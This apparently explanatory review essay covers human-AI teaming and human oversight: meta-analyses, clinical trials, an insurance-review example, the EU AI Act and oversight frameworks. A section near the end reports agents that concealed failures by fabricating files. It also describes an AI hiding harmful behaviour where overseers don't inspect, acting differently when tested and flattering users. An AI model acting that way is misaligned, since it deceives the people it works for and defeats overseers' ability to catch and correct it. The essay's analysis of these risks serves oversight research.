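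Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. Human-AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.23). On average, their performance fell between that of the two partners. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the loss relative to the better partner disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at the studies from 2022 and 2023.

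The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI.

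If the errors were unrelated, the formula above gives r for each task. With birds, the pairs correctly settled about 86% of the cases that only one partner got right, whereas people who always trusted themselves would have correctly settled 61%. With hotel reviews, the pairs correctly settled about 60%, whereas always trusting the AI would have correctly settled 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, a designer can learn something about r by testing the person alone, and the strongest version of the joint view, in which separate scores have no predictive value, is wrong.

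Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. Its October 2026 run covers 1,955 effects from 420 papers. Pairs of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 effects allowed the second comparison. Results varied widely between experiments, and the researchers did only small checks of the agents' work.

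Pairs did better, by both comparisons, when the person and the AI had different parts of the task. In most of the experiments from the earlier analysis, each made a complete decision and the person then chose, which is closer to the overlap that Hollnagel recommends. Critics of function allocation therefore cannot assume that overlap is better than division. But the finding doesn't vindicate the Fitts list, because the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the benefit of dividing the work as a hypothesis to test in controlled experiments.

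### Clinicians, and AI that does as well alone

Medical studies have found similar results. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can help clinicians, but that clinician-AI pairs rarely achieve synergy. Clinicians gained more when they looked at the case and the AI's output at the same time than when they first judged the case alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones.

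Evidence on people working with large language models was still thin in mid-2025. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies, of which two gave comparable figures for diagnostic accuracy. Combining those two, they estimated that clinicians with AI were right 1.59 times as often as those without, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, too wide to show whether AI helped or hurt. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians with AI did not always outperform it.

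Two trials that used the same written cases and scoring scheme are more informative. In the first, summarised in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors used either ordinary reference sources alone or those sources plus a language model. The model barely helped them, although it scored far higher by itself. Everett, Bunning and colleagues then tested a different way of working in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the clinician's, point out where the two disagreed and criticise each diagnosis. Of their 70 clinicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis first and 43 gave their own answers first.

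Two smaller comparisons show how much the outcome can vary with the task. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* covers decisions on five cases. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals rated texts about end-of-life care in an intensive care unit.

| Task and measure | People alone | AI alone | Together |
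|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, unmodified model (median score) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Diagnosis, model set up to collaborate (average score) | 75% | 87% | 85% with AI first, 82% with AI second |
| Chinese medicine cases (average points) | 29.0 | 33.8 | 33.6 |
| Written explanations (share rated 4 or higher) | 65% | 53% | 85% |

The two diagnosis trials support the joint view. Doctors working alone scored about the same in both trials, as did the AI working alone (its median was 92% in the first and 89.5% in the second). Yet in the second trial, the AI raised the clinicians' scores by 7 to 10 percentage points. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to the new way of working. However, the trials used different groups of doctors, and 32% of those in the first had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the second.

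The clinicians also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases where the clinician answered first, compared with 3% where the AI answered first. Everett and colleagues had told the model to disregard the clinician's answers, but found that those answers sometimes swayed it anyway. This influence makes the AI less useful as a second opinion, and a test of the AI alone would not have revealed it. Among clinicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 8%.

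The same trial is also evidence that pairing an AI with a person may not raise its average score. The AI alone did at least as well as both groups of clinicians, and the differences were not statistically significant. The Chinese medicine cases gave the same result. Only the written explanations showed clear synergy, which fits the 2024 finding that pairs gain more when they create something than when they choose between options. Hollnagel and Woods claim that designers have to test the pair, not that it will do better, so these results don't contradict them. But the results do mean that a hospital cannot justify keeping a doctor in the process just by assuming that a doctor and an AI will do better together than the AI alone.

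The label "AI alone" overstates how much the AI did by itself in these trials. In the diagnosis trials, the written cases already included the patient's history, physical examination findings and test results. In a clinic, somebody has to ask the questions, examine the patient and decide which tests to order, and neither trial assessed how well people or AI would do this.

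## Human oversight of AI as the work of one system

A hospital may want a doctor to catch an AI's worst mistakes even if the doctor does not raise the AI's average score. This is human oversight, in which people monitor an AI system and step in to prevent or correct harm. Usually the designer has the AI do the task and a person check the result, which is a function allocation much like those based on the Fitts list. The designer assumes that the person will catch errors as well as before.

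### A reviewer with 20 hours

In a hypothetical example, an AI decides 1,000 insurance claims and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who judged each claim before seeing the AI's answer would catch 90% of those errors, so the insurer expects 5 to get through. In practice, the reviewer sees the AI's answer first, finds it plausible and searches less carefully for reasons against it. If this cuts the catch rate to 40%, 30 errors get through. The insurer would not find this problem by testing the AI and the reviewer separately, because the AI is still right 95% of the time and the reviewer still catches 90% of errors when working alone.

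The reviewer also needs time. At three minutes a claim, 1,000 claims take 50 hours. The reviewer has 20 hours, which is enough for 400 claims. If the AI makes E errors, a share q of them are among the claims that the reviewer reads, and the reviewer catches a share c of those, then

errors let through = E(1 − qc).

| Claims reviewed | When the reviewer judges | Hours | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|
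| All 1,000 | Before seeing the AI's answer | 50 | 5 |
| All 1,000 | After seeing it | 50 | 30 |
| 400 at random | After seeing it | 20 | 42 |
| 400 at random | Before seeing it | 20 | 32 |
| 400 that contain 40 of the 50 errors | Before seeing it | 20 | 14 |

With only 20 hours, judging first prevents 10 errors and choosing the right claims to review prevents another 18. But the insurer would probably choose claims by the AI's own confidence, which would miss any errors the AI makes confidently. The table also leaves out errors the reviewer adds. A reviewer who wrongly changed 2% of the 950 correct decisions would create 19 new errors.

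The reviewer could instead hurry and spend 72 seconds on every claim. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades on 82 exam answers, which is less than 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check them all, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline grades. The study recorded their experiences and needs, so it can't show which approach catches the most errors.

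The time an overseer can give to reviewing also varies. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes a submarine technician who would monitor security alerts from a network of nearly a thousand nodes while operating the combat system. The technician is busiest in shallow, crowded water, where a real intrusion would also do the most damage. Systems that send only the riskiest cases to a person are usually designed as if that person's capacity were constant. Conklin and colleagues propose estimating workload from data the submarine already records, such as its depth and the number of vessels nearby, and holding back low-value alerts when workload is high. They have not yet tested whether these data predict when reviewing gets worse.

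### What an overseer must be able to do

When people and AI are analysed as one system, an oversight arrangement has to specify what the overseer can see, predict, redirect and recover, and how quickly. Christoffersen and Woods call seeing and predicting "observability" and redirecting "directability". Recovery and time come from Hollnagel's theory of control.

Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps by itself, is tidying a firm's customer records. The overseer can see which records it has merged and, from its plan, what it will delete next. The overseer can also restrict it to one region without starting again, and a backup can restore lost records. If the agent deletes a thousand records in a second and the overseer needs a minute to understand a warning, a stop button helps little. The firm then depends on the backup, or on a rule that the agent must wait for approval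 before deleting anything.

In medicine, Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, adopts three similar requirements from earlier work by Zhang and colleagues. Clinicians should be able to detect and correct an AI's errors, which should be "non-critical", meaning that a wrong suggestion cannot by itself settle the diagnosis or trigger treatment. The last requirement is the most useful for oversight because it protects patients from errors that nobody notices. Greengrass would also test clinicians later with the AI switched off, to see whether relying on it had weakened their own reasoning. This framework has also not been tested.

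Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, overseers must be able to monitor for anomalies, interpret outputs, intervene, and override, reverse or disregard what the system produces. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

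These duties cover much of what the joint view recommends, and the mention of automation bias shows that the legislators knew an AI's output can affect its overseer's judgement. But knowing about a bias may not be enough to overcome it. In the nursing experiment, participants could not reliably tell when the AI was right. The duties also set no minimum time per case and no catch rate, so the insurer could give its reviewer all these powers and still let 42 errors through. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticise governance frameworks in general for specifying what overseers must do but hardly addressing whether they realistically can.

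The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

### Two proposals from 2026

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for designing oversight. The framework distinguishes a task layer, which contains the AI, its users and their organisation, from an oversight layer, which contains the overseers with their own tools and organisation. Overseers monitor the task, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and their actions change what they monitor next. This is close to Hollnagel's control cycle. The task layer also sits inside the oversight layer, as one joint cognitive system can sit inside another.

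One of their examples is an AI that looks for bleeding on head scans. A radiologist corrects a wrong report while the patient is still waiting. A clinical safety officer tracks the AI's false alarms over a longer period, and a committee may then restrict the AI's use to certain groups of patients. This division matters in the insurance example because a reviewer who works claim by claim can't fix a shortage of 30 hours. Someone who oversees the whole process has to notice the shortage and either hire more reviewers or give the AI fewer claims.

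The framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. Gaube and colleagues turned it into a template, which they filled in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. But no experiment has compared oversight designed with the template to oversight designed without it. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many AI agents interact, and that such systems may need built-in limits before anyone deploys them.

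Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic. They extend Bainbridge's irony of automation to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone using an agent must pursue their own goal while approving the agent's actions and checking its steps. Repeated requests for approval lead to "approval fatigue", and users who no longer do the work lose the skill to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI on human feedback. If they count a tired overseer's quick approvals as successes, the AI may learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful checking even rarer.

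Mitchell and colleagues propose six kinds of remedy. Developers can add deliberate friction, for example by having overseers record their own judgement before they see the AI's, and can request approval only for actions that need human judgement. Organisations can monitor how carefully overseers work, train them, schedule breaks and rotations, and stop people from giving approvals that benefit them. For example, they can monitor overseers by planting known errors in the AI's output and counting how many the overseers catch. This directly measures the overseer and the AI as a pair, though a small test is imprecise. If the insurance reviewer caught 8 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from about 19% to 64%. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that managers could use such monitoring for workplace surveillance.

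Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper that relies on earlier studies and on software developers' accounts of their own work. The evidence supports several separate claims, including that people over-rely on AI and that skills fade without practice. But nobody has yet shown the whole feedback loop in a deployed agent, and Mitchell and colleagues have not tested their remedies together. Some of the evidence is also only distantly related to oversight. For example, they cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is weak evidence of whether an overseer will miss a fraudulent payment. Their slogan is also too strong, because an overseer who regularly does the task unaided, as they recommend, may keep the necessary skill.

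The answer to the claim that people will simply adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, is more convincing. A search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a long plan is still running.

### Xu's two collaborating agents

Xu and Gao (2023) apply the term "joint cognitive system" to AI in a different sense. In *Applying HCAI in Developing Effective Human-AI Teaming*, they propose "human-AI joint cognitive systems", in which a person and an AI are cognitive agents who work as teammates. They build on Hollnagel and Woods, and like them hold that performance depends on how well the person and the machine work together. They describe both agents using the three levels of Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and predicting what will happen next. The agents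 share goals, trust, decisions and control, but the human leads and has ultimate authority.

Co-agency starts from what the whole system does, so Hollnagel and Woods can include a checklist or a steering wheel without asking whether it is an agent. Xu and Gao instead start from two information processors and connect them through an interface, which is close to the approach that Hollnagel and Woods wanted to replace. Function allocation also returns in Xu's (2025) *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, where the allocation between human and machine intelligence is dynamic and based on "their respective strengths". Changing the allocation during the work answers the complaint that the Fitts list is static, but somebody still has to compare the person with the machine.

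Xu and Gao's framework requires human authority, but they do not show that people can exercise it. They want the human to be the final controller of an automated car in an emergency, when a person has the least time to understand what is happening, so a driver could have final authority without being able to control the car. Still, they are right that designers must decide who has final authority, a question that co-agency leaves open.

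The two-agent picture is also narrow. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) points out that models of human-machine teaming tend to assume one person and one machine, although responses to wildfires and pandemics involve many teams and technologies. Xu addresses this with a "joint cognitive ecosystem" of several human-AI systems. Hollnagel and Woods did not need a separate concept because their joint systems could already contain smaller joint systems.

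### An AI with other goals

Hollnagel and Woods assume that the purpose of a joint system is usually that of its human part. A misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, would not fit this assumption. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files. They warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer will not inspect could hide harmful behaviour there. Ordinary hazards, such as ice on a road, do not adapt to the operator's attention in this way. The UK AI Security Institute has also found that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor.

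Defenders of the joint view can reply that control does not require agreement. A joint system is in control if it avoids unwanted outcomes, and an analyst can count the AI's behaviour among the disturbances. The analyst would then redraw the boundary so that the overseer, the monitoring tools and an independent record of the AI's actions form the system that keeps control, and the AI is part of the process that this system controls. Conflicting goals are also familiar in the field. Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, describes how workers and other interested parties "jostle" to pursue their goals when new technology arrives.

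This reply saves the concept but weakens its main method, which is to test the person and the AI together. Such a test predicts how they will do later only if the AI behaves in the test as it will in use, and a misaligned AI might not. Researchers therefore also have to study the AI by itself, to see what it does when it seems to have no overseer.

### Who answers for the outcome

An organisation that treats a person and a machine as one unit may blame "the system" for a failure and nobody in particular. Xu and Gao's recommendation of "shared responsibilities" between driver and car raises this concern, since a car cannot pay damages or lose its licence. Gaube and colleagues warn of the opposite problem, that overseers may become scapegoats for failures they had no real power to prevent.

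Analysing people and automation as one system does not require assigning blame to the system as a whole. The central point of the "Laws of Responsibility" in Woods's 2002 paper is that people create, operate and modify machines for human purposes, however autonomous the machines may be. Joint analysis can also help to assign responsibility, because it identifies who could have changed the outcome. In the insurance example, an investigator who looked only at the reviewer's missed errors would overlook the designer's choice to show the AI's answer first and the manager's decision to allow 20 hours for 50 hours of work.

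Analysing people and AI as one system does not determine how much blame each deserves or who must act when something goes wrong. An organisation still has to assign each duty to named people and give them the power to carry it out.

### Machines that are no longer literal-minded

In his 2002 paper, Woods also states what he calls Norbert's Contrast, after Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Artificial agents are "literal minded and disconnected from the world", whereas people are sensitive to context and have a stake in what happens. Hollnagel and Woods make a related claim about interfaces that adapt to their users in a passage of their 2005 book that Bade quotes. They argue that controlling something requires a good model of it. They wrote that machines "are not good models of users" and were unlikely to become so for the foreseeable future, so adaptive interfaces would work only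 in narrow, well-understood settings.

Current AI fits these descriptions less well. A language model can often work out what a vague request means and adjust its answer to the person asking. It can also have faults that a literal-minded machine would not. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that some models endorse users' behaviour more often than human judges do, and that users prefer such models.

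Woods allowed for some change, writing that people and computers tend to fall back to their opposite starting points without continued effort. A defender could say that AI developers have put in a great deal of effort, and that their models may still turn literal in unfamiliar situations. But this defence can explain away almost any machine that handles context well. The point about having a stake is stronger, since an AI that wrongly refuses a claim loses no savings of its own.

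A better reply is that the case for joint analysis never depended on machines being literal-minded. An AI that adapts to its users behaves differently with different people, so testing it alone reveals less about how it will perform in use. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, for example, clinicians' answers influenced GPT-4. The book's premise that controlling something requires a good model of it also implies, uncomfortably, that an AI with a good model of its overseer has part of what it would need to control the overseer.

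However, designers can no longer assume that the person will supply the context and judgement that the machine lacks. Norbert's Contrast resembles a very short Fitts list in making this assumption, and it has become dated in the same way. As AI improves on unusual cases, designers will need to test whether a particular overseer still catches its errors. If the overseer does not, the remaining argument for keeping one is that a person with a stake in the outcome should have final authority, even if that does not improve accuracy.
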